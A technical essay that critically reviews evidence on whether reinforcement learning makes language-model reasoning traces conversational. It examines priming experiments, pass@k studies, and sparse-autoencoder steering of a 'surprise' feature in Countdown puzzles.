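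To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed selected ones, fine-tuned Llama on these solutions, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen, especially when the examples contained backtracking. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text as long as the real examples, left Llama's accuracy at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone was not enough.

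One condition used only solutions that displayed the four habits but reached the wrong answer. Llama did just as well after these as after correct solutions. It apparently needed the examples to learn a way of searching, and reinforcement learning then taught it to reach correct answers. The wrong solutions may also have taught something besides the habits, such as how to lay out a series of attempted sums, so the result is stronger evidence for the effect of the habits together than for the effect of any one of them.

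Reinforcement learning also amplified only some of the behaviours in the examples. When the examples contained all four behaviours, Llama came to backtrack and verify more, but to use subgoals and backward chaining less. When the examples paired backtracking with only subgoals or only backward chaining, that second behaviour persisted.

In a final experiment, the researchers changed the text that Llama learned from before reinforcement learning. They used a classifier to check 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent even there. They then assembled two sets of mathematical text of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in these behaviours and one with almost none. Under reinforcement learning, Llama improved about as much as Qwen if it had first been trained on the rich set, but its improvement was limited if it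 had been trained on the other.

Together, these results are the best causal evidence in the dispute, because the researchers changed the starting habits and the outcome changed. They concern checking and backtracking, and none of the conditions varied whether the text read like a conversation.

### Whether training extends what a model can solve

A related argument is about abilities rather than habits. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and a large k shows how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

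Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained model's average success rate is 45% and the base model's is 1%. With 256 attempts (k = 256), the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem at least once, since 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92, while the trained model averages only 50% because it still never solves the second problem.

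Yue and colleagues found this crossover across several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test at k = 128, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. They concluded that reinforcement learning made good solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's output could widen that range.

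With so many attempts, the base model could have reached some correct answers by luck. To check, the team read its reasoning on 25 very hard questions it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Some of the base model's correct solutions to the hardest competition problems were long and reflective, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' findings.

They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model would be likely to write a given text. The trained models' solutions were already plausible output for their base models. It would take little compute to apply the same test to the "society of thought" experiment, by calculating how likely the untrained Qwen-2.5-3B was to write two-voiced traces from step 120. If those traces scored about as well as its ordinary output, training would have added little that the model couldn't already produce.

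Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement under random rewards also suggests that training amplifies existing abilities. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come largely from something the model could already do. Amplification can therefore produce a large gain, at least in that model, though this doesn't show that every gain comes from amplification. Kou and colleagues cite papers by Zhao and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues, alongside Yue's, for the broader view that rewards for correct answers mostly sharpen abilities the model already has.

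*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities when training follows a curriculum, usually an ordering of problems from easier to harder. This could work because easier problems can teach the parts of a harder solution separately. If a solution needs three separate moves and the base model makes each one 1% of the time, it would produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts, too rarely for a normal training run to reward it. If easier problems first raised each move to 50%, the full solution would appear about once in eight attempts, and training could reinforce it.

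The solution in that example uses only old moves, but it would be new in practice because no realistic number of samples from the base model would contain it. Yue and colleagues describe the ceiling they found as a limit of current methods, and name continued scaling and better exploration as possible ways past it. Their tests therefore don't settle what much longer training would do.

A sustained exchange between two voices could arise the same way, from questions and objections that the base model already writes but rarely combines in one trace.

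### Old mechanisms and new timing

Two studies examined the models' internal workings. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce a reasoning model's performance using its base model. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 types, based on the model's activations. For each type, they found a vector that steered the base model towards that type of reasoning when added to its activations.

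The researchers then ran both models side by side. When both would have written the same next token, the researchers kept that token. When they differed, the reasoning model's activations determined which type of reasoning should come next, and the base model wrote the token with the matching direction added. The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this hybrid closed. For example, if the base model scored 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid would have closed 75% of the gap.

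For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average, adding a direction at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models fine-tuned on R1's output, hybrids closed an average of 11%. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while fine-tuning on another model's traces gives it new ones.

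The ninth model, QwQ-32B, was fine-tuned before its reinforcement learning, and its hybrid closed only about 20% of the gap. By this measure it resembles the fine-tuned models much more than the ones trained by reinforcement learning alone, which is another reason not to credit reinforcement learning with QwQ's conversational style.

The hybrid gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which runs alongside it throughout. The researchers also chose the directions to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens. Models trained only by reinforcement learning may also have changed less from their base models, which would make them easier to imitate regardless of what they had learned. Still, a few directions can't contain the answers to mathematics problems, so most of the ability must have been in the base model.

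Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that fine-tuning put a representation already present in the base model to a new use. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model fine-tuned on R1's output, and ran its reasoning traces through the original Llama base model. From the base model's activations, they extracted a direction associated with the moments just before the traces backtracked. Adding this direction to the fine-tuned model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not have this effect.

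The base model therefore already represented something relevant to backtracking, but fine-tuning had to connect it to the behaviour. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that directions in the base model work poorly for models fine-tuned on R1's traces. Ward and colleagues tested only one model and did not test reinforcement learning. They offer the result as proof that such representations exist and don't claim to explain backtracking as a whole. They also found that backtracking and the direction could each appear without the other. Even random noise made the fine-tuned model write "wait" noticeably more often, though the chosen direction had a larger effect.

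### How traces change under longer training

In their discussion, Kim and colleagues write that as models compute more before answering, "reasoning traces evolve from isolated monologues into structured dialogues". If rewarding accuracy steadily pushed models in that direction, longer training should make traces more conversational, but the available evidence is mixed.

Gandhi and colleagues saw the opposite change in Qwen on Countdown. Earlier in training it commented on its attempts in words, as in "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one solution after another, without comment, until it found the right one. This may be the same change as the decline in perspective shifts after about step 160 in Kim and colleagues' run.

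In some runs, models shifted towards checking their work with code. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model in two stages and counted words associated with reflection. In the second stage, the model used Python code to verify results much more, while terms like "re-check" became relatively less common and the other keywords held steady. *SRPO* describes a model that solved a problem in mathematical prose and then wrote a program to check the answer. A model that checks its work with code has little need for a second voice to question its answers.

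OLMo-3 went in the opposite direction, at least for the word "wait", whose rate climbed to 17 per 1,000 tokens by step 1,900 and ended at about 12. The model interrupted itself more, but its text read less and less like two people talking. The share of uses in the standard form, with a capital letter and a comma, fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, and sentences beginning with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" nearly doubled as a share of all uses, and one solution contained the word 36 times.

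The training recipe seems to matter more than the length of training. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, the rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting value. Over the same number of steps, the recipe used by OLMo-3's developers raised it to 1.58 times. When the developers first fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces, later reinforcement learning barely changed the rate and restored much of the standard punctuation.

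Long training can also make traces hard for people to read. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. When DeepSeek tested a smaller model, its traces became steadily less consistent in language during training unless a separate reward discouraged mixing. Kou and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o3 developed hard-to-read terms that became more frequent during reinforcement learning. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether people can read the trace, so it would not preserve a readable dialogue unless the dialogue helped the model find answers.

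## Fine-tuning on dialogue before reinforcement learning

If dialogue helps a model find correct answers, a model that already knows how to write dialogue should learn faster when rewarded for correct answers. Kim and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning small base models on written conversations before reinforcement learning and comparing them with models fine-tuned on single-voiced solutions. The models that had seen conversations learned faster. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* calls this perhaps the strongest single piece of evidence in the study, because "the only difference was the format". The published examples suggest that the content differed too, since some of the conversations also demonstrate how to notice and correct a mistake.

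### How the authors made the examples

The experiment had three conditions. In the baseline, the base model went straight into reinforcement learning. In the other two, it was first fine-tuned, either on 500 dialogues (conversational priming) or on 500 single-voiced solutions to the same problems (monologue priming). All the models then trained on Countdown with the same accuracy-based reward.

Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, about ten times the size of the models being trained, wrote both the dialogues and the single-voiced solutions used for fine-tuning. It produced 3,600 dialogues, split equally among those with two, three and four characters. The authors selected 600 that reached a correct answer, 200 for each number of characters, and set aside 100 of them for validation. The single-voiced examples were correct solutions to the same 600 problems. The fine-tuning was light, with only about 40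 updates from five passes through 500 examples in batches of 64.

The dialogue prompt called for characters with distinct personalities, expertise and reasoning styles, and then a realistic conversation among them. It warned against being "overly positive or polite" and added that "disagreements can be helpful for the reasoning". The monologue prompt called only for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

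The paper illustrates both formats with the Countdown puzzle of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. In the dialogue, an extroverted mathematician begins with 30 − 25 = 5, and an analytical engineer suggests multiplying by 4. The mathematician points out that this gives 20 when they need 32. The engineer offers to recalculate, and the group settles on (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In the monologue, one voice subtracts 25 from 30, adds 3, multiplies by 4 and confirms that the result is 32. Both versions check a result against the target, but only the dialogue includes a failed attempt.

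None of the three longer pairs in the supplement is a Countdown puzzle, although the methods section describes the fine-tuning data as Countdown dialogues. One pair is about number theory, one about assigning outfits to fashion models, and one about people swapping coloured balls. The data may have been broader than described, or these pairs may come from a different batch. If the data were mostly Countdown, failed attempts were probably more common than in these three pairs, because that puzzle usually takes some trial and error.

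### What the curves show

The paper reports the primed models' accuracy at a few points in training, and *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* adds an accuracy figure for the unprimed Qwen model.

| Model and training step | No priming | Monologue priming | Conversational priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 6% | 28% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | No figure given | 5% | 11% |
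| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | No figure given | 18% | 40% |

At step 40, Qwen primed on dialogue was ten percentage points more accurate than Qwen primed on monologue, which was 22 points more accurate than Qwen with no priming. About two thirds of the dialogue model's lead over the unprimed model could have come from fine-tuning on worked solutions of any kind. The two primed models later reached almost the same accuracy and the unprimed model eventually caught up, so dialogue made Qwen learn faster but didn't make the final model noticeably better.

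A ten-point gap is far larger than chance would produce with 1,024 test puzzles, but it's a fairly short lead in training steps. By step 40, the monologue-primed model had gained an average of 0.7 points per step. At that rate, it would have needed about 14 more steps to reach the dialogue model's step-40 score.

With Llama, by contrast, the gap between the conversation-primed and monologue-primed models widened as training went on. The monologue-primed model levelled off at around 18% accuracy, less than half that of the conversation-primed one. Unprimed Llama learned more slowly than either.

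The paper's main text says that conversation-primed models "consistently improve faster and reach higher asymptotic accuracy", but the caption to the curves says that the two kinds of priming "both eventually converge". The first description is true only of Llama and the second only of Qwen, so the evidence for a lasting benefit comes from Llama alone.

Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of Llama's gap would reappear if they trained it again. The 18% accuracy is also surprisingly low, since Llama reached about 30% without priming in Gandhi and colleagues' very similar set-up. The two experiments may differ in length and other details, and the discrepancy suggests that Llama's progress on Countdown depends a good deal on them.

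### Correction comes along with the conversation

Kim and colleagues point out that the two sets of examples cover the same problems and give the same correct answers. They conclude that "conversational structure itself" drives the improvement, rather than exposure to correct solutions or knowledge of the task. The matching rules out easier problems or better answers as the explanation, but not other differences in the reasoning that leads to the answers. The number-theory pair contains an important difference of this kind.

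The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two whole numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. Both solutions use 8a and 8b for the numbers, where a and b have no common factor, and get ab = 14. The single voice accepts both possible pairs, (1, 14) and (2, 7), gets sums of 120 and 72, and answers 72. In the dialogue, a methodical mathematician wrongly rejects (2, 7), an error that would have made the answer 120. A quick-witted partner objects that 2 and 7 have no common factor. The mathematician admits the mistake, and they arrive at 72.

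A model trained to reproduce this dialogue practices writing as two people. It also practices noticing a mistake and recovering from it, which it can't do with the matching monologue.

Selecting only correct dialogues adds to the problem, because any serious mistake in one of them must have been corrected before the end. The monologues also had to be correct, but a model without reasoning training seldom corrects itself. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in seven model families and found self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' responses but only 3% to 15% of the ordinary models'. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct's monologues were therefore probably mostly free of corrections, as all the published ones are.

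Practice in correcting mistakes could easily be enough to produce the benefit. Gandhi and colleagues had already shown that examples of backtracking without multiple characters could bring Llama up to Qwen's level on Countdown.

The other two published pairs are evidence against this explanation, because their characters never disagree. In the ball-swapping problem, three characters take turns reporting the swaps, with an occasional remark such as "Good idea to use a visual". If most of the 500 dialogues were like this, practice in correction couldn't explain much, and the conversational form would become a more likely explanation. Using the study's judge to count the corrections in the fine-tuning data could settle this.

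The three printed dialogues are also roughly 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 times as long as their monologues, counting the descriptions of the characters. Length alone probably isn't enough to help, since Gandhi and colleagues got no benefit from equally long placeholder text. But a model that has learned to write more working may try more sums per puzzle. If each sum had a 5% chance of hitting the target, a model that tried four sums would solve about 19% of its puzzles, and one that tried eight would solve about 34%. The second model would have more rewarded answers to learn from early in training, whether or not its sums came with conversation.

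The character descriptions may also work as instructions. One character in the ball-swapping dialogue likes to "double-check every step of their reasoning". The model learned to write these descriptions itself, so after fine-tuning it might begin a puzzle by describing a careful checker and then reason like one. A solution written in a single voice might have the same effect if it opened with a promise to double-check every step.

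The monologue and dialogue can even use different mathematics to solve the same problem. In the fashion-show problem, the monologue multiplies 5 × 4 × 3 to get 60, while the dialogue first finds 10 ways to choose three models and then 6 ways to dress them.

### The missing control

The experiment needed monologues with the same mistakes and corrections as the dialogues. For the number-theory problem, the monologue could read: "The pair (2, 7) is out, because 2 and 7 aren't coprime. Wait, they have no common factor, so the pair is allowed." A language model could rewrite all 500 dialogues this way while keeping every calculation and roughly the same length. Adding these monologues and a set of dialogues without mistakes would separate the effect of the dialogue format from the effect of correcting mistakes.

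| | No mistakes | Mistakes made and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **One voice** | The study's monologues, as far as the examples show | Missing |
| **Several voices** | Some of the study's dialogues | Others of the study's dialogues |

If monologues with self-correction worked as well as the dialogues, the conversational form would be adding little. If the dialogues still did better, the evidence that the form helps would be much stronger than it is now. Dialogues without mistakes would be a second test, because any advantage they had over the existing monologues couldn't come from practice in correction.

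The Llama experiment accidentally comes close to the missing control. The authors merged the different characters' lines into a single reasoning block to keep the two formats comparable in length. If the number-theory dialogue were merged this way, it would contain a wrong rejection, "Wait a second", an explanation and "You're right. I overlooked that", with no tags marking the speakers. A reader could easily take that for one person thinking aloud.

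Llama nevertheless showed the larger and longer-lasting benefit. Separately labelled speakers are evidently not necessary for the effect, which is some evidence against the idea that a cast of distinct characters produces it. The merged text still had some conversational wording, such as "You're right", so the result doesn't show that such wording is irrelevant. Because it used merged text, the Llama run also isn't an exact replication of the Qwen one.

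In their discussion section, Kim and colleagues state the conclusion slightly differently, attributing the benefit to "the procedural scaffolding provided by conversational organization". If this scaffolding includes proposing a step, objecting to it and repairing it, the experiment supports the claim reasonably well. But a single voice can do all three, so the result would be evidence for the procedure that the conversations demonstrate rather than for conversation itself.

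### The transfer to political fact-checking

The authors also tested whether the benefit carries over to a very different task, judging political claims. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on Countdown dialogues and then used reinforcement learning to train them on the new task. The data were 23,299 claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which the authors reduced to true, half true and false.

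The conversation-primed models improved faster early in training than models with no priming. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* finds this transfer compelling, but the test had no monologue condition. On Countdown, monologue priming alone had put Qwen 22 points ahead of the unprimed model by step 40, so some benefit from fine-tuning on worked solutions is to be expected. The comparison models had received no fine-tuning, although the caption to the curves calls their condition "single-voice", which could suggest that they had learned from monologues.

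The dialogues also came from a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. GPT-4.1 is more capable, and its examples may have been clearer or more carefully reasoned. The change of model doesn't bias a comparison between two kinds of priming, because there was only one kind, but it makes the result harder to relate to the Countdown curves.

The task also allows a simpler explanation. A model with 3 billion parameters and no access to sources often can't know whether a claim about a particular vote or budget is true. It may instead learn that certain kinds of statement are usually false, or just learn to write some reasoning and choose one of the three labels. Fine-tuning on any worked solutions could help it learn to write reasoning and choose a label. The result is decent evidence that fine-tuning on one task can speed up learning on another, but almost no evidence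 about dialogue in particular.

### Other models trained to reason in dialogue

Eight months before the "society of thought" paper, *DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to reason explicitly as a conversation. The researchers prompted QwQ-32B and the base model Qwen2.5-32B to reason through characters in a setting, and trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. In one example, the trained model discussed one question in a "Quantum Café" and the next in a "Theoretical Physics Hall" with new characters.

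Shu and colleagues present the original QwQ as an example of monologue reasoning and count its repeated "Wait..." as a sign of poor focus. Kim and colleagues use the same model as one of their two main examples of a society of thought. The two groups don't necessarily disagree about what QwQ writes, since whether its traces are monologues or dialogues depends on the definition. Shu and colleagues themselves suggest, following Minsky, that one could attribute each "Wait..." to a "reflection agent".

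Shu and colleagues compared the two styles by putting one to ten questions into a single prompt. They used mathematics and science questions from three tests.

| Questions per prompt | Original QwQ | QwQ after dialogue training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 82.6% |
| 10 | 75.1% | 78.6% |

The dialogue version did slightly worse than the original when a prompt contained one question and better when it contained many. The difference was greatest on AIME competition problems, where the dialogue version scored 37.7% with ten questions per prompt, compared with 26.7% for the original.

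This experiment doesn't isolate the conversational form either. The dialogue version had received extra reinforcement learning, but it was compared with the original QwQ rather than one given the same extra training as a monologue. Its advantage on bundles of questions could also come from keeping the questions apart. When the original QwQ failed, it sometimes answered only the first question or kept jumping between questions. Starting a new scene for each question would help prevent both problems, but a plain heading might also help.

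Countdown presents one puzzle at a time, so the single-question result is more relevant to it, and the dialogue version had no advantage on single questions. This is only weak evidence against Kim and colleagues, because QwQ already reasoned well in its own style, and Shu and colleagues note that switching styles can reduce performance. Shu and colleagues also measured accuracy after training, whereas the main benefit for Qwen in the priming experiment was speed.

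The benefit of fine-tuning on dialogue may also depend on model size. Shu and colleagues cite a comparison by Wen and colleagues (2025) of ordinary monologues with structured formats such as self-critique and self-debate. The structured formats helped mainly smaller models and could hinder larger ones. A benefit in models with 3 billion parameters might therefore shrink or disappear in the much larger models that people use for reasoning.

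*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes preparing a model for debates with other models by training it both to solve problems alone and to weigh up conflicting answers. The model attempts each problem several times, earning +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The method discards problems on which every attempt earns the same reward, so each remaining problem has both right and wrong answers to discuss. The training teaches critical evaluation and the use of others' answers together, so an improvement can't be traced to one or the other.

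Research on fully trained models comes closest to separating the effects of dialogue from those of correction. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate among copies of one model with isolated self-correction, in which each copy reconsiders its own answer without seeing the others'. One test used ten copies of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B over three rounds. Under self-correction, accuracy stayed at its starting level of 73.6%, and the share of problems that at least one copy solved stayed at 75.0%. Under debate, that share fell to 73.0%, so for some problems the correct answer was lost from every copy. Debate also required considerably more computation.

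Exchanging views was thus no better than reconsidering alone, at least for this model and without guidance on how to debate. The experiment used separate copies that saw one another's finished answers, rather than voices within one trace, and the model rarely changed its answers in either condition. Still, the design compares self-correction with exchange, which the priming experiment does not.

### What priming can reveal about spontaneity

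A conversation-primed model writes dialogue because it was trained to imitate 500 examples of it, so its behaviour can't show whether an unprimed model would develop the pattern. The experiment is relevant to a later stage, when the model already produces some dialogue and training could strengthen it. If dialogue makes learning faster, that would support the authors' explanation of why conversational behaviours increased in the unprimed run, but it wouldn't show how they first appeared.

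Even this argument requires evidence that the primed models kept conversing as their accuracy rose, but the published curves for conversational behaviours come only from the unprimed model. Training also put some pressure on Qwen to stop conversing, because its dialogues used a different tag for each speaker, while the format reward required an ordinary reasoning block and answer block. If the authors applied that rule as written, Qwen had to give up at least the layout of its dialogues to earn the full reward.

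A primed style can vanish completely during reinforcement learning, as "Wait" did in Kou and colleagues' fine-tuned model. Conversationally primed models could likewise have kept the useful habit of trying again but stopped writing the characters who demonstrated it. Scoring the primed models' traces every ten steps, as the 2026 study did for the unprimed model, would show whether the reward preserved the conversation or only the corrections.

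## Steering a conversational feature inside a model

Fine-tuning on dialogues teaches a model several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of conversation. Kim and colleagues also tried an intervention that needs no new training. They found a direction in a trained model's activations associated with exclamations such as "Oh!", and pushed the activations along it while the model worked on Countdown puzzles. Accuracy doubled. This is the study's best evidence that something about the conversational style affects the answers. But the push also seems to have made the model reason for much longer, and the longer reasoning alone could explain the gain.

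### Features and steering

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the model in this experiment, each list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means much by itself, because each pattern is spread over many numbers and overlaps with other patterns.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to describe these lists in more readable terms. This one has 32,768 features, and each feature has its own direction, d, which is also a list of 4,096 numbers. Given the activations h at some token, the autoencoder calculates a strength z for every feature and tries to rebuild h by adding up the directions:

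h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training favours a close match but also few active features, so nearly all the strengths are zero at any one token. Each feature therefore tends to be active in a fairly narrow range of contexts, which people can read and try to summarise.

Steering uses the directions to change the model's behaviour. The researcher picks a feature and a strength, s, and replaces the activations with

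h′ = h + s × d

Suppose a toy model has only two activations, with h = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8). With s = 10 the new activations are (9, 9), and with s = −10 they are (−3, −7). The later layers then compute the next token from the altered numbers. Kim and colleagues added the vector at layer 15, one of the model's middle layers, for every token. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses the same method to push models towards chosen reasoning strategies, but only for a limited number of tokens at a time.

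### How the authors chose feature 30939

To find conversational features, Kim and colleagues collected about 50 passages of general text for each feature in which that feature was active. A small model, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, classified each passage as coming from a conversation or from one person's thought. The share of conversational passages is the feature's conversation ratio. They chose feature 30939 from those that had a ratio above 50% and usually activated within the first four tokens of a sentence.

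The feature has a conversation ratio of 65.7%, in the 99th percentile, and is active on only 0.016% of tokens. Gemini-2.5-Pro summarised it as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". The researchers chose it because research on human conversation suggests that expressions of surprise signal a shift between contrasting perspectives.

That is a sensible reason, but going by the percentile figure, about 300 other features have a conversation ratio at least as high, and the paper gives no separate results for any of them. The ratio is also approximate, since a figure of 65.7% based on 50 passages has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. About a third of the feature's passages weren't conversational, which is unsurprising because people also say "Oh!" to themselves when they realise something.

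A label of this kind describes when a feature is active in ordinary text, but it may not describe what happens when someone forces the feature on. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes this distinction in its subtitle, between a label that names "an activation regime" and one that names "a causal axis". Steering pushes the model in the feature's direction at every token, while the feature is normally active on one token in several thousand.

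### Accuracy and behaviour under steering

The study tested seven steering strengths, from −15 to +15. On 1,024 Countdown problems, the model solved 27.1% without steering, 54.8% at +10 and 23.8% at −10. Accuracy was lower at +15 and −15, which the study attributes to excessive steering, and its later analysis excludes those two strengths.

With steering at +10, the model solved more than 280 extra problems, a gain far too large to be chance. At −10 it solved only about 34 fewer, so chance could account for some of that loss.

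Gemini-2.5-flash-lite marked the answers, which is odd because a few lines of code could check them. According to the methods section, an answer counted as correct if its value matched the target. A strict check would also confirm that the answer uses only the given numbers, because the model being tested often uses others. Gemini might also be more likely than a program to accept a wrong answer when a long trace ends in a confident "Perfect!" Still, the marking would have to be very inaccurate, and mainly for steered traces, to produce a gain of this size. It more likely shifted the percentages a little.

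Steering changed the traces as well as the answers. The table gives the average change in the number of instances per trace.

| Behaviour | From 0 to +10 | From 0 to −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answering | +2.20 | −0.83 |
| Perspective shift | +1.16 | −0.97 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.06 | −1.35 |
| Reconciliation | +0.42 | −0.05 |
| Verification | +5.82 | −2.30 |
| Backtracking | +0.88 | −1.14 |
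| Subgoal setting | +0.62 | −0.17 |
| Backward chaining | +0.81 | −0.35 |

The first four rows come from regressions that adjust for the length of the trace. The last four come from paired tests, which compare the same problems with and without steering but do not adjust for length. The large rise in verification may therefore partly reflect longer traces.

Changes in conflict and backtracking match the accuracy results poorly. Negative steering removed more of each than positive steering added, but it lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, while positive steering raised it by 28. If conflict between perspectives drove accuracy, the loss at −10 would probably be much larger. The relationship may not be linear, and accuracy has less room to fall when the model already fails most puzzles. But these figures don't support the idea that disagreement in particular helped.

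The study also used a path model to divide the gain. The four cognitive behaviours account for .066, or 6.6 percentage points, and a direct effect of steering accounts for the remaining .228. The study interprets the direct effect as "more effective exploration of the solution space". As in the earlier path analysis, though, the direct effect is just the part of the gain that the measured behaviours don't explain, so it could include better arithmetic or more attempts per puzzle. The model doesn't include the four conversational behaviours as intermediate steps, so it can't show how much of the gain came through them.

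### Random features as a control

Strongly steering any feature might change a model's accuracy, so the 2026 study compared 300 randomly chosen conversational features with 300 randomly chosen non-conversational ones. The model attempted 16 puzzles with each feature, steered at twice its highest activation in the sampled text. Accuracy was 4.2 percentage points higher with the conversational features (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). Feature 30939 produced a much larger gain than either group.

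This is good evidence that the doubling was not a general effect of disturbing the model. It's weaker evidence that conversation was the cause, because conversational features had to have an above-average conversation ratio and tend to activate near the start of a sentence, while non-conversational features needed only a below-average ratio. Features that activate at the start of sentences probably include many for openers such as "first", "so" or "let's", which can affect how a solution proceeds even outside conversation. A fairer control would have drawn both groups from features that tend to activate near the start of a sentence.

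The 4-point figure also compares the two groups with each other, not with the unsteered model. If pushing this hard in an arbitrary direction tends to damage reasoning, steering conversational features may only have damaged it less. But features needed only an above-average ratio to count as conversational, a threshold well below 30939's 65.7%, so the average effect of strongly conversational features could be greater than 4 points.

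Sixteen puzzles are too few to judge any single feature. Among 300 features with no effect, about four would get at least nine of 16 puzzles right by luck, which would look like doubled accuracy. We therefore can't tell whether feature 30939 is exceptional or dozens of others would do as well. Testing the strongest conversational candidates on all 1,024 puzzles would answer this and address the concern that 30939 was picked by hand.

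### Personality and expertise features

Kim and colleagues then asked whether steering made the model's activations more varied. They took short descriptions of all 32,768 features from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue. GPT-4o-mini had written each description from the passages that activate the feature most. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite classified 5,455 of the features as related to personality and 15,436, nearly half, as related to expertise.

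The study used two measures of variety. Coverage is the number of different features in a category that are active at least once in a trace. Entropy measures how evenly the activity is spread among them, and is calculated as −Σ p log p, where p is each feature's share of the activity. (The paper's formula has raw token counts in place of shares, presumably a slip.) If two features are active, coverage is two however the activity is divided, but entropy is 0.69 if they share it equally and 0.33 if one has 90% of it.

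With steering at +10, coverage rose by about 316 personality features and 391 expertise features, and entropy rose by 0.262 and 0.096 respectively. A much longer trace has many more chances to activate a rare feature, so it helps that all four figures come from a regression that adjusts for length. The adjustment would be less reliable if nearly all the steered traces were long and nearly all the unsteered ones short, because the regression would have few traces of similar length to compare.

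The lists of features that rose most are weaker evidence than the totals. Of the 16 expertise features in the supplement, 13 concern numbers or mathematics, such as "numeric values and their mathematical operations". A model that tries more calculations would activate these more often without simulating any new expert.

Two features appear in both lists under different descriptions. Feature 26139 is described as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" in the personality list and "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties" in the expertise list, with identical activation figures. Feature 14476 is described as emotional themes in stories in one list and as quantities and their units in the other. At least one description of each feature must be wrong or incomplete, and in traces about Countdown the mathematical one seems more likely to be right.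 The personality list also includes a feature for gambling and casinos.

The personality feature that rose most, "informal expressions of confusion or frustration regarding societal issues", is more naturally explained by the frequent "hmm" in steered traces. The added variety may still be real, but it looks more like variety within one long, hesitant calculation than like a larger number of characters.

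### The long-reasoning explanation

The paper prints the model's attempts to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77 at three steering strengths. The unsteered trace is seven tidy sentences, about 120 words, with no hesitation. In it, the model uses 2.5, 1.5 and 3, which are not among the given numbers, and its final expression equals 127.6. The trace at −10 is similar. The model miscopies 52 as a second 54 and ends with an expression that equals 100.

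The trace at +10 opens with "Okay, so I have this problem" and runs to more than 600 words, even with a long stretch omitted. The model tries sums that fail, considers division, notes that there is no 3, and arrives at (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. This solution is correct and needs only addition and subtraction, so a model that kept trying combinations of the four numbers would have a good chance of finding it.

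The feature marks "Oh!", but the printed text contains "oh" only once, compared with nine uses of "wait" and six of "hmm". The trace uses "I" throughout and never addresses a second person. It reads much like the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

This suggests a simpler account of the result. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B learned to write long, searching traces by imitating R1, but for some reason it often didn't do so on these puzzles. Steering it towards an informal, spoken opening may have switched it into that style, which includes many more attempts and checks. The gain would then come from long reasoning, which the conversational feature merely triggered.

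The weak baseline fits this account. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues found that five models trained on R1's output, including this one, averaged 27.6 sentences per response on 100 varied tasks, compared with 14.4 for ordinary models. If the seven-sentence trace is typical of the unsteered model on Countdown, something about the set-up was suppressing its usual behaviour.

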